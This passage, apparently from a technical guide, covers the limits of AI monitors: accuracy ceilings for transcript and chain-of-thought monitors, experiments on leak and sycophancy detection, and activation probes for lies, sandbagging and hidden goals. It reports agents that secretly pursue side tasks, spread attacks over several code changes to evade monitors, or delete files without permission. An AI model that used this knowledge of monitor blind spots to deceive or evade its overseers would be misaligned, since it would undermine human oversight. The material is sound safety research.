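The same formula shows how much rare blind spots lower the ceiling. If 90% of violations are unlike anything in clean traffic and the other 10% are distributed exactly like clean cases, TV is 0.9 and the ceiling is 95%.

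A single transcript can't prove a violation of a two-run property, but Xu warns that this doesn't imply a TV of 0. If sycophantic models happened to write more warmly than honest ones, a monitor could beat chance by flagging warmth, even though no single transcript would prove a violation. The ceiling on the monitor's accuracy depends on the particular pair of distributions, and it can fall if the monitored model changes its style.

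A similar limit applies to monitors that read the chain of thought. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) compare the best possible monitor that reads both the prompt and the chain of thought with the best that reads only the prompt. They prove that reading the chain improves accuracy by at most √(2I), where I is the *mutual information* between the chain and the label given the prompt. This measures how much the chain reveals about the label that the prompt does not. The chain adds nothing if I is zero, and at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points, if I is 0.005 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

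### Splitting the shortfall into three

The bound assumes that the monitor can flag any set of inputs it likes. A real design can flag only some sets, namely those that some rule in its function class picks out. Let TV_H be the largest value of P₁(F) − P₀(F) over the sets that a class H can flag. The same proof then gives the class its own ceiling, ½ + ½ TV_H, which is never higher than the general one. The distance between a monitor's score and 100% splits into three parts, none of them negative:

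1 − balanced accuracy = [½ − ½ TV] + ½ [TV − TV_H] + [½ + ½ TV_H − balanced accuracy]

The first part, which Xu calls *irreducible*, comes from the input. The second, *knowledge*, comes from the limits on what the class can express. The third, *utilisation*, comes from falling short of the best monitor in the class.

For the monitor that compares the language of a question with the language of the reply, suppose the two combinations of English and French under each label are equally common. The input always determines the label, so TV is 1 and the irreducible part is zero. A weighted sum with a threshold can do no better than flag both kinds of mismatch and one of the two kinds of match. It then catches every violation but wrongly flags half the clean cases, so TV_H is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the ceiling for this form is 75%. If the trained monitor scores 60%, the missing 40 points are 0 irreducible,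 25 knowledge and 15 utilisation, and more training could recover at most the 15 utilisation points.

Anwar and colleagues split the error of a practical chain-of-thought monitor differently, into how badly it predicts the model's output from the chain and how badly it judges an output. They call the first part the "information gap", but it is a weakness in how the monitor reads the chain, not an input failure in the sense used here. Using the monitored model as its own monitor removes this gap, but no choice of monitor removes Xu's irreducible part.

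### An experiment with a known ceiling

Nobody knows TV exactly for ordinary traffic, so Xu built test cases in which it is known. Each of 40 fields in a customer record, such as a delivery address, has a pool of four interchangeable values. For each case, a program draws two values from one field's pool and assigns them by coin flip, one to the customer and one to another customer of the same service. The assistant then states the customer's own value in a clean case and the other customer's value in a leak. Swapping which customer each value belongs to turns any clean case into an equally likely leak with the same transcript, so P₀ and P₁ are identical and TV is 0.

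Xu made leaks gradually more visible by drawing the leaked value from a different field's pool in a fraction λ of them. This produces absurd replies, such as a delivery address of "O+". Because the pools don't overlap, TV equals λ, and the ceiling rises linearly from 50% to 100% as λ goes from 0 to 1.

Nine language models from 2024 and 2025 acted as monitors, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. At λ = 0, the case described earlier, they all scored at chance, a result that doesn't depend on the model. At λ = 1, a 20-line program that checks whether the value belongs to the field's pool scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. Xu found no sign that the more capable models did better, though with nine models only a large effect would have shown up. The 60.9% average may be a poor guide to how a monitor built on a current model would perform.

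Most of the shortfall at λ = 1 came from poor utilisation. Adding an instruction to check whether the value was the right kind for the field closed 61% of the gap for the seven models that received it, and Xu leaves the remaining 16.2 points unexplained. A control experiment isolated the effect of missing knowledge. Its leaked values came from the field's own pool but always included one value that the test program had chosen in advance. Anyone who knew that value could have scored 100%, but the models had no way to identify it and averaged 49.8%.

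Xu then returned to leaks that one transcript can't reveal and varied the information and procedure given to the monitor. The monitor received just the transcript, or also a second run of the same request with the other customer's data changed, or also the customer's true value from storage. Some monitors received an explicit rule to compare the two values and block the reply if they differed.

| Information | Without the rule | With the rule |
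|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% (the model imagines the second run) |
| A second run, actually executed | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The stored true value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

Neither ingredient was enough alone. The models' imagined second runs were useless because they matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, while random guessing among the four values would have matched 25% of the time. In 62% of cases the model repeated the value it had already seen, and it then nearly always approved the reply. When it invented a different value, the rule required it to block the reply, but it did so only 15% of the time. When the models were given the option to answer that they couldn't verify the reply, which was the right answer here, they chose it in 12.6% of cases. Otherwise they fell back on a default verdict. Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked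 81% of the clean replies.

A test with a newer model also suggests that more information is not enough by itself. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash full transcripts of agents, including every tool call, and the source code of the grading program. The model missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the full grading system found. With the audit logs added to its input, it missed the same 12 and raised two more false alarms. The grading system caught the violations by running a program that checked the details of the tool calls against the rules.

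Xu repeated the experiment with sycophancy, using only transcripts in which the model's verdict agreed with the user's opinion, so that honest and sycophantic models produced the same text. Monitors again scored at chance with one transcript (49.6%), and also with an imagined second run (50.2%). With an executed second run and the comparison rule, they averaged 83.9%, but individual monitors ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o mini scored in the high nineties on leaks and 50% on sycophancy. GPT-4o dropped from 99% to 89% when it received the rule. In agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns, monitors given a single transcript stayed at chance. With a second run and the rule, five of seven monitors held steady or improved as sessions grew longer, while the other two lost up to 39 points. A developer who adds a second run therefore has to test it with the particular monitor, property and session length.

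### What a second run costs

One run in each condition is enough to reveal a difference only if the monitored system always gives the same reply to the same request. Otherwise the monitor has to compare frequencies, which takes many runs. Suppose a model endorses a claim 50% of the time for one group of users and 60% for another. After 100 runs in each condition, the standard error of each observed frequency is about 5 points, so the difference is hard to distinguish from noise. Xu proves that detecting a difference of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² runs in each condition. That is 100 runs for a difference of 0.1 and 10,000 for 0.01, up to a constant factor.

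Those figures are for replies with two possible values. Replies with more possible values take more runs to compare, because the monitor has to estimate how often each one occurs. With 10,000 possible replies and a difference of 0.1, the formula that Xu cites gives around 10,000 runs, not 100.

Comparing only one part of the reply takes much less computation. When the assistant was free to reword its replies, models told to compare only the stated value scored 88.4% with two runs, 99.3% with four and 99.8% with eight. The theoretical best scores are 87.5%, 99.2% and 100%. The best scores for two and four runs are below 100% because the other customer's data, which is drawn afresh for each run, sometimes comes out the same every time and hides the leak.

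A monitor that compares only one part of the reply cannot detect a leak anywhere else in it. Xu added a second place where a leak could occur, a detail the assistant mentions in passing, and tested both a narrow and a broad comparison.

| Comparison | Leaks in the requested value caught | Leaks in the passing detail caught | Clean replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (requested value only) | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
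| Broad (any difference) | 100% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

There is a formula behind this trade-off. Suppose a reply has m parts, each equally likely to carry the leak, and each part varies harmlessly between runs with probability q, independently of the others. A monitor that compares s of them has a balanced accuracy of

½ [1 + (s/m)(1 − q)^s]

With ten parts and q = 0.1, comparing nine or ten of them works best but reaches only 67%. With 100 parts, comparing nine or ten is still best, and the maximum drops to about 52%. Reducing q raises the maximum. If the monitor compares the meaning of each part instead of its wording and this brings q down to 0.01, comparing every part of a ten-part reply gives 95%. The formula assumes that the parts of a reply vary independently, which they rarely do, but the developer can measure q by running the same clean request twice.

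### Why a program should do the checking

The handwritten pairs in the first version of Xu's test show how easily people and models misjudge what an input reveals. The leaked value was larger or later in 25 of the 28 pairs, a bias that two language models missed but a simple calculation, the *sign test*, exposed. If either value were equally likely to be larger or later, the 28 comparisons would have 2²⁸ (about 268 million) equally likely outcomes. Only 3,683 of these have the leaked value ahead at least 25 times. Doubling that count to allow for a bias in either direction, then dividing by the total, gives the probability of about 3 in 100,000 mentioned earlier.

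Correcting the flaw changed the conclusions. One model had seemed stuck at 50% whatever help it received, but it reached 79% on the corrected test. Reasoning had appeared to make the monitors worse, but that result reversed. The average for models that had the stored value but no rule fell from 90% to 68.2%, because they had partly relied on the size of the number instead of the stored value.

So the developer should leave this check to programs. Where possible, the developer should choose at random which member of each pair is the violation, because the two distributions are then equal by construction. A program should compare the inputs character by character and try crude rules on the whole test set, such as flagging long replies, large numbers or particular words. In the long agent sessions, a check of this kind caught two pieces of filler text that accidentally contained values from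 the pools. If a crude rule reliably beats chance, the input must carry some signal. The failure of every rule tried is weaker evidence that it carries none, because an untried rule might succeed.

### One transcript or many

*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) examines which properties a program can check at run time. In its framework, a monitor watches events one by one and can't take back a verdict. It can detect a violation of "failure never occurs" as soon as a failure happens, but it can't confirm that the property holds while the system might still fail. No finite observation can confirm or rule out "recovery happens only a finite number of times." These difficulties arise because runs may never end. Aceto and colleagues note that every property of a single run becomes monitorable if the run has finished and the monitor can see its end.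 A saved conversation is such a run, so the remaining question is whether it contains the relevant events.

Some requirements that compare several runs can't be confirmed or refuted by observing runs alone. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) contrasts two cases. If every two runs must agree on when some event occurs, two runs that disagree refute the requirement. If each run must agree with at least one other run, no number of observed runs can refute the requirement, because a missing match may still appear. Nor can they confirm it, because the next run may have no match. A developer would face this problem when checking that, for every harmless request a model refuses, there is some rewording it accepts. The paper solves the problem in some cases by giving the monitor knowledge of the program that produces the runs. Even for properties that don't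 mix "every" and "some", deciding whether monitoring is possible can be very hard. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) proves this decision problem PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

The runs can reach the monitor in two ways, which *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) calls parallel and sequential. In the parallel case, a fixed number of runs arrive together, for example when a developer repeats a request with one detail changed. *Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2024) shows how to generate monitors for this case automatically from a formula. For a large class of formulas, these monitors flag every violation and never give a wrong verdict.

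In the sequential case, runs arrive one after another without limit, as they do in a deployment log. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for this case, designed for systems that should treat similar cases alike. It stores every past decision and raises an alarm when a new input is close to an old one but their outputs are far apart. For networks with more than 350 million parameters, it took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per decision. It can catch a violation only if both runs in the pair have already appeared in the traffic.

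Judging transcripts together gives the monitor more input than judging them one at a time, but less control than a deliberate second run. Thousands of logged conversations could show that a model endorses claims more often when users believe them. But an honest model would show the same pattern if believers and doubters asked about different claims. A second run avoids this problem by changing the user's opinion while keeping the claim the same.

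Logs are better suited to harm that is spread over many transcripts. Xu describes how Stein and colleagues (2026) pooled evidence from sets of 10 to 600 transcripts to find abuse that no single transcript revealed. But more text is not always better. Xu also describes a study by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026) in which an AI agent spread an attack over several changes to a codebase. The agent could still evade monitors that were only given more of the history. When the researchers added a monitor that tracked suspicious links between the changes, the share of gradual attacks that evaded detection fell from 93% to 47%.

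## Testing whether the monitored model's activations carry the property

A probe takes as input activation vectors from layers and tokens that the developer has chosen. The developer therefore needs to check whether those vectors carry the property, and whether they carry it before the monitor has to decide.

### What activations can add to the text

Let t be all the text that the monitored model has processed so far, and θ its weights. The model computes its activations from t and θ alone, so we can write the activations as a function A(t, θ). If two situations share both t and θ, they produce the same activations, and by Mahran's lemma no probe can separate them.

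| What differs in the pair | Text the model has processed | Weights | Can the activations differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world (the test log is out of date) | same | same | no |
| Alternative outcome (recovery time under standard care) | same | same | no |
| Belief (the log shows the failure or stops before it) | different | same | yes |
| Instructions that the monitor doesn't receive, before the same reply | different | same | yes |
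| Hidden goal (two models give the same denial) | same | different | yes |

Activations contain no information about the outside world beyond what the model received as input or learned in training. If a shop's assistant states the wrong delivery address, a probe can help only if the assistant had information about whose address it was. But activations can reflect instructions that the monitor never receives. They can also reflect the model's weights, so a probe could distinguish the two identical denials of a hidden goal.

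For a single model with fixed weights, activations can't contain more information than the text that went into them. This follows from the *data-processing inequality*, which says that processing data can lose information but never add any. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* applied this theorem to probes in 2020. Activations normally don't lose any of the text either. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely give different activation vectors at the last token. For any two prompts, the squared distance between those vectors is a very smooth (*real-analytic*) function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, just as a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere has only finitely many roots. This function isn't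 zero everywhere, because at least one setting of the weights gives the two prompts different vectors. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of being in the set where the distance is zero, and gradient descent can't move them into it. The theorem has conditions, and rounding the numbers could break it, but billions of comparisons on six models found no two prompts with the same vector.

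If the text determines the answer, the activations do too, in principle. A probe benefits from computation the model has already done. The digits of 2,491 determine whether it is prime, but no weighted sum of the digits can identify primes in general. If the model has worked out that 2,491 is 47 × 53 and one entry of an activation vector records that it found a factor, a weighted sum of the activations is enough. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) make this precise in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, with a measure of information that accounts for what the observer can compute. Unlike ordinary information, usable information can increase through processing. Similarly, to work out a model's beliefs from the text alone, a monitor would have to know the weights and simulate the model.

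### Choosing the layer, the token and the moment

A model with 40 layers that writes 500 tokens has 20,000 places to put a probe. Developers either train probes at many of them and keep the best, or rely on a rule of thumb such as "use a middle layer". *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) warns that a poor guess can make a signal look absent when it isn't.

Researchers had two language models steer an agent through small mazes and trained probes to predict from the reasoning which of four moves the model was leaning towards. They chose tokens without labels by using the *Jacobian lens*, which estimates the words an activation disposes the model to produce, and keeping the tokens where it gave the most probability to direction words. On GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained on these tokens had a balanced accuracy of 80.0% on them and 60.9% on random ones (chance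 is 25%). The choice of layer mattered much less, and accuracy hardly changed between layers 11 and 20. The relationship between the lens's probabilities and the probe's accuracy held when they excluded direction words and the tokens next to them, so the probe wasn't just recognising the word "left". The lens alone predicted the move only 26.6% of the time, so it can help find the signal, but a probe still has to extract it. The lens may be harder to use for deception, which has no equally obvious list of words.

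The best layer also depends on the property. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found that nearly all the benefit of activations for detecting lies came from the layer closest to the output. They also built probes to detect whether a company had answered an auditor's query with a small classifier's response to some other input. For these probes, the layer closest to the input also helped, plausibly because later layers had discarded details of that input.

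When probes are tried at thousands of places in a model, some will score well by luck, so the final test needs different data from the data used to choose where to probe. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, chose layers by cross-validation and relied mainly on test sets unlike the training data. They also found that the layer where a probe detects a behaviour best can come well after the layer where adding the probe's direction to the activations changes the behaviour most. Explaining a behaviour may therefore require a different layer from flagging it.

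The choice of token also determines when the monitor can decide, because an activation reflects only the text up to its own token. A probe on the last token of the prompt lets the monitor stop a reply before it starts. *I've Decided to Leak* (2025) used such probes to predict whether a model would reveal its confidential system prompt, and they reached AUROCs above 0.9 even on new system prompts and new attacks. These probes can't always predict what a model will do, because models choose words partly at random. If a model leaks in 30% of its replies to a prompt, the activations before the first word are the same in all of them, so a probe can at best estimate the 30% chance of a leak.

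Some properties don't exist yet at the start of a reply. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared activation probes with a monitor that read the chain of thought, using two large reasoning models. On easy recall questions, the probes predicted the final answer much earlier than the monitor did. Using the probe to decide when to stop the model cut token use by up to 80% on these questions with similar accuracy, but by at most 30% on difficult science questions, presumably because the model was still working out the answer. A probe applied early in the reasoning would fail on those difficult questions because the activations would not yet carry the answer.

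Other probes run only after the reply is finished. One detector that Cooney and colleagues tested adds the question "did you lie in the last message?" and reads the activations at the model's yes or no. To block a lie with this detector, the developer has to hold back the reply until the model has answered the extra question.

### Comparing the probe with text and output scores

A monitor that reads the text might do as well as a probe, so a good probe score doesn't show that the developer needed activations. Goyal and colleagues tested this on lies told by four open models. They trained detectors on the question and the reply, then added the probabilities the model gave to its words, and then added activations one layer at a time. The first layer of activations raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less. Detectors trained on 3,000 transcripts without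 activations had an average AUROC of 0.90. Adding one layer of activations raised that to 0.98, and 100 transcripts were then enough to reach 0.92.

The gain of 0.13 probably overstates the advantage over a good text monitor. Goyal and colleagues' probe received the text as compressed word counts, and the lies were wrong answers about whether a statement was true, which a capable language model could often have recognised. The advantage also depended on the kind of lie. For kinds missing from the training data, the average AUROC with every layer fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one of these, in which a model under pressure picks an answer it wouldn't otherwise give, adding activations gave worse results than word probabilities alone.

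Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes with much stronger language models that read the agent's actions. In a test where AI agents secretly pursue a side task, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best language model. The gap was wider at a false-positive rate of 1%, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the steps taken after the side task began than the language model Kimi K3 did. But the agents had been instructed to pursue the side task, and the text monitors were not given that instruction. The activations may have carried traces of the instruction, and a real saboteur might not have one.

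Scoring a text monitor and a probe separately doesn't show whether the probe adds anything. If each catches 80 of 100 lies, together they might catch anywhere from 80 to all 100. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore measure what activations contribute beyond the baseline's information. For a monitor, this means training one version on the text and another on the text plus the activations, then comparing the two. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), several lines of research have found that access to a model's internals helps less than hoped when the transcript is already enough to determine the answer.

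Between text and activations lie the *output scores*, or *logits*, the numbers from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next token. A developer who uses another company's model may be able to get some of these but no activations. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, tested how much of the information in the activations survives in them. They showed models an image and asked a yes-or-no question such as whether it contained a blue sphere. They then trained linear probes to recover facts about the object from the activations or from the scores for the one-word reply. These are the balanced accuracies for Qwen3-VL-8B:

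| Fact about the object | Chance | Activations (best layer) | Top 2 scores | Top 30–40 scores | Only 20 scores visible per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 12% | 85% | 14% | 84% | 48% |
| Shape | 33% | 100% | 37% | 87% | 64% |
| Size | 50% | 89% | 56% | 73% | 67% |

The two highest scores, in practice those for "yes" and "no", contained little information beyond the answer. The longer lists contained information about facts that the question hadn't mentioned, and even the 20 scores that many commercial services provide predicted those facts well above chance. A developer without access to activations should therefore test the output scores before concluding that the property can't be detected.

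A well-chosen question can make lies detectable from just two of a model's scores. Hollinsworth and colleagues added "Did you respond truthfully?" after the denials of eight models with hidden goals and compared each model's scores for "No" and "Yes". The median AUROC was 0.913, about the same as the 0.908 of their most flexible probe. But their best probes did better than this self-report on the agents with secret side tasks.

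### Removing the text that gives the behaviour away

Researchers often produce examples of deception by telling a model to deceive. A probe can then score perfectly by detecting the instruction rather than anything about the model's intentions. Bajwa and Poesio avoid the most obvious form of this problem by applying the probe only to text that is identical in the honest and deceptive examples. In each pair of prompts, one describes the assistant as honest and the other as deceptive. Both ask for a fact and contain the same true reply with its last five words cut off, and the probe reads only the tokens of that reply.

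Hiding the instruction's tokens from the probe doesn't remove the instruction's influence, because each activation in the reply also depends on earlier tokens. The reply's activations may therefore differ because the model intends to deceive, or merely because the instruction contained the word "deceptive".

A simple check can at least catch a probe that recognises single words. At the *embedding layer*, before any other processing, a token's vector depends only on which token it is, so a probe there should score at chance when the wording is matched. In *MIRAGE* (2026), a probe for an agent's intent had a perfect AUROC of 1.000 at this layer, but it fell to chance (0.500) once the prompts in both conditions ended with the same token. Probes at later layers still averaged 0.999, so their signal did not come from the last token alone. *The Illusion of Intent* found that other intent probes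 relied more heavily on keywords.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. When it filtered out tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts and chains of thought, the probes' AUROCs fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. It then used models trained to show a behaviour without putting it into words. On these models, probes for bias scored 0.58, against 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and probes for sandbagging scored 0.51, against 0.89. A developer who had run only the unfiltered test would have expected a useful sandbagging monitor, but on these models it performed at about chance.

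These figures don't prove that the activations lacked the property. The comparison changes the model as well as the text, and a model trained to do badly may not represent its poor performance as deliberate. Cooney and colleagues tried to separate such explanations by producing the same behaviour through training and through instruction. When they trained models to lie about hidden behaviours, the median balanced accuracy of the probe with the follow-up question fell from 81% on prompted lies to 65%. When they instructed ordinary models to hide a belief about the user's gender, the probe scored 85%. This suggests that the training caused the drop. Another probe, which averages over the reply's tokens, was near chance even on the instructed version, so it seems unsuited to this kind of lie whether the model is trained or instructed to tell it.

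The same experiment shows why the developer should check AUROC before deciding that a signal is absent. On the trained models, the averaging probe had a balanced accuracy of 52% but an AUROC of 0.75. It ranked lies above honest replies fairly often, but Cooney and colleagues had set its threshold on ordinary chats, and that threshold was in the wrong place. A wrong threshold can also make a probe look better than it is. When Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in the published calibration code for an earlier version of this probe, its detection rate at 1% false positives fell from at least 96% to 73.2%.

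Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested seven of these trained models, along with one of their own, using probes that read several layers and were trained on far more varied data. With the chain of thought removed, the probes still reached an AUROC above 0.9 on five of the eight models. The activations of those models did carry the property, and the earlier probes had failed to extract it. One probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the property is absent. The evidence is stronger when several probe designs fail across all layers and plausible tokens, with enough training data, on a model that other tests show to have the belief in question.

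### Signals that training can erase

Sometimes a wide search finds nothing. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, looked for a signal of how badly a model predicts the next token. Much of what a probe finds here is the model's confidence, which is already available from the output scores. Carmichael therefore measured the correlation between the probe's score and the prediction error after controlling for confidence and the length of the activation vector. These controls removed 60% of the raw correlation on average across 14 models.

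Pythia is a family of models trained on nearly the same text with the same general method, so researchers can compare their designs. The designs differ in their numbers of layers and *attention heads*, the components in each layer that fetch information from earlier tokens.

| Pythia model | Layers | Heads per layer | Remaining correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 0.301 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 |
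| 410M | 24 | 16 | **0.105** |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | **0.106** |
| 1.4B, text without duplicates | 24 | 16 | **0.100** |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.240 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 |

All three runs with 24 layers and 16 heads had correlations below 0.15, the level Carmichael treats as the limit of detection. No layer did better, and a more flexible probe raised the correlation only slightly. The 1.4B model had a correlation of 0.314 after 1,000 training steps, but both it and the 1B model lost the signal partway through training, and only the 1B model recovered it for good. The 1.4B model still ended up better at predicting text than the 1B model, so a developer couldn't have guessed from its performance that the signal had gone.

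Those activations still identify the text, by the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, but they no longer carry the information in a form the probes could read.

The paper's title is stronger than this evidence supports. No other Pythia model has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the comparison can't show which of the two matters, or whether a third difference is responsible. The training method evidently matters too, because Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have the same number of layers and heads and vectors of the same length, but their correlations are 0.093 and 0.313. The target is also very different from deception. Carmichael's probe was near chance on fluent falsehoods even in models that had kept the signal, and nobody has shown that signals of lying disappear in the same designs. Still, the result shows that a model can lose a signal that others in its family keep.

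### Misconduct without deception

A probe for deception may also find nothing in a harmful model because the model is not being deceptive. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) found that such probes can miss a model that does not represent its harmful conduct as wrong.

If an agent deletes a customer's files, believes this was the right thing to do and says so when asked, its statement is not a lie under the function lie(r, b). A lie detector that doesn't flag this statement is correct, and moving it to another layer or training it on more lies won't make it detect harm. Cooney and colleagues similarly argue that even an honest model could have undesired goals that it isn't aware enough of to report, so developers also need to look for those goals directly. For the agent, a suitable target would be "deleted files without permission", which a monitor can check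 against the agent's action log and list of permissions.

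## Testing whether a probe's form can express the rule

Even when a model's activations encode a property, a linear probe can detect it only if some choice of weights and threshold gives the right labels, so the developer needs to know whether such a choice exists.

### Four points that no line can divide

An activation vector with n entries is a point in n-dimensional space. In two dimensions, the points whose weighted sum equals the probe's threshold form a line, and the probe flags everything on one side of it. In thousands of dimensions, they form a *hyperplane*. Labelled examples are linearly separable if some hyperplane has all the violations on one side and all the clean cases on the other. In two dimensions, the *convex hull* of a group of points is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A line can separate the violations from the clean cases exactly when their convex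 hulls don't overlap.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, study a target they call policy mismatch, which covers both answering a harmful request and refusing a harmless one. Let x₁ be 1 if the request is harmful and x₂ be 1 if the model refuses. A mismatch occurs when exactly one of them is 1, a rule that logicians call *exclusive or*, or XOR. The monitor for mismatched languages failed on the same rule. A linear probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t would have to meet four requirements:

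| Case | x₁ | x₂ | Correct label | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, answered | 0 | 0 | clean | 0 ≤ t |
| Harmful, refused | 1 | 1 | clean | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |
| Harmful, answered | 1 | 0 | mismatch | w₁ > t |
| Harmless, refused | 0 | 1 | mismatch | w₂ > t |

Adding the two requirements for clean cases gives w₁ + w₂ ≤ 2t, while adding the two for mismatches gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. No linear probe can satisfy both. On a graph, the clean cases are at opposite corners of a square and the mismatches are at the other two. The diagonals cross at (½, ½), so that point lies in both convex hulls.

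Adding the product x₁x₂ as an input fixes this. The expression x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals 0 for both clean cases and 1 for both mismatches, so any threshold between 0 and 1 separates them. The third input that fixed the language monitor was the same product.

As with the language monitor, a linear probe can still reach a balanced accuracy of 75% if the four cases are equally common, but its AUROC is then always exactly 0.5. Raising w₁ lifts "harmful, answered" above "harmless, answered", which improves the ranking, but it also lifts "harmful, refused" above "harmless, refused", which worsens it by the same amount. The same holds for w₂. If a linear probe has a much higher AUROC on a target of this kind, something else must explain it. When Lee and Kondor combined real scores for risk and refusal, a linear rule reached 0.906 and a rule with a product reached 0.976. The linear score was probably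 high because the cases were not equally common. If a model rarely refuses harmless requests, nearly all its mismatches are at one corner of the square, and a line can separate that corner from the other three.

### Testing a sample with linear programming

With thousands of entries nobody can draw the graph, but a program can settle whether a given sample is separable. It looks for weights w and a threshold t that satisfy

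w·xᵢ − t ≥ 1 for every violation, and w·xᵢ − t ≤ −1 for every clean case.

The number 1 only sets the scale, because multiplying w and t by the same positive constant doesn't move the hyperplane. The unknowns appear only in weighted sums, so this is a *linear program*, which standard software solves reliably. The software either returns suitable weights or proves that none exist. As in the XOR proof, it does this by adding up the requirements in a way that produces a contradiction.

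By Kirchberger's theorem, any inseparable sample in d dimensions contains an inseparable subset of at most d + 2 examples. That subset has at most four points in the plane, but may need as many as 4,098 when the vectors have 4,096 entries, so a developer who inspects a few cases at a time can easily miss the problem.

A single wrong label can also make a sample inseparable. The usual remedy is to let each example miss its requirement by an amount ξᵢ ≥ 0, and to minimise the total of these amounts. A total of zero means that the sample is separable. If a few examples account for most of the total, the developer should check their labels. If the misses follow a pattern, such as including every harmless refusal, the probe's form is the more likely cause.

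### Why a perfect fit can mean nothing

A separable sample is much weaker evidence. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many ways of labelling p points a hyperplane can produce. The points must be in *general position*, which in the plane means that no three lie on a line. If the probe has N adjustable numbers (its weights and its threshold), the count is

C(p, N) = 2 × [C(p−1, 0) + C(p−1, 1) + … + C(p−1, N−1)]

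where C(p−1, k) inside the brackets is the number of ways to choose k things from p−1. Four points in the plane with N = 3 give 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. For the corners of a square, the two missing ones are XOR and its opposite.

When p is no larger than N, the sum includes every term and the count is 2ᵖ, the total number of possible labellings. A linear probe on 4,096 entries has N = 4,097, so it can fit any labels on 3,000 examples in general position, including labels assigned by coin flips. A perfect score on those 3,000 examples therefore does not show that the activations carry the property or that a linear rule is the right form.

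For larger samples, the lecture notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* give an approximation to the share of labellings that a hyperplane can produce, ½[1 + erf(N√(2/p) − √(p/2))], where erf is the error function from statistics. For the same probe it gives:

| Examples | Share of labellings that a linear probe can fit |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 100% |
| 8,000 | about 98% |
| 8,194 | 50% |
| 8,400 | about 1% |

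The share of separable random labellings drops sharply around p = 2N. With 100,000 examples, almost no random labelling is separable, so a perfect fit would point to a real regularity, though it might be a shortcut. Few developers have that many labelled examples of lies. They can instead test the probe on examples it wasn't trained on, or first use other data to reduce the activations to a few dozen numbers. Shuffling the labels and retraining also helps. If the probe fits the shuffled labels perfectly too, its training score is no evidence that it found a real regularity.

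### The same information under another description

Whether a linear probe can read a property also depends on how the developer defines the property. OthelloGPT is a small language model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, in which one player has black discs and the other white. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes on the model's activations were right only 62% to 75% of the time when they classified discs as black or white. Probes that classified discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, reached 99%.

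The two descriptions, colour and ownership, differ by an XOR with whose turn it is. A disc is black if it belongs to the player to move and that player is Black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the player to move is White. A probe for colour therefore has to multiply ownership by whose turn it is, while a probe for ownership needs only a weighted sum. A developer who tried only colour might have concluded that the activations barely encoded the board. Trying another definition of the target takes less work than building a more complicated probe.

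The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space, which a linear probe requires. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, which covers all the features a network uses, from a weak version, which covers only some. They cite several counterexamples to the strong version. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, three other models arrange the numbers they add in a spiral, and an older type of network uses concentric layers to encode a word's position. These counterexamples don't refute the weak version, but a developer can't infer from it that any new property is represented linearly. In two models, for example, researchers found a linear representation of the relation between a country and its capital but not of the relation between a company and its chief executive. The theory that explains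 why linear representations arise covers only a model's last layer, and most probes read earlier layers.

Suppose the seven days of the week lie in order around a circle in two dimensions. A linear probe separates flagged days from the rest with a straight line, which crosses the circle at most twice, so the flagged days must be next to each other. The probe can therefore flag the weekend, or Wednesday alone, but not exactly Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

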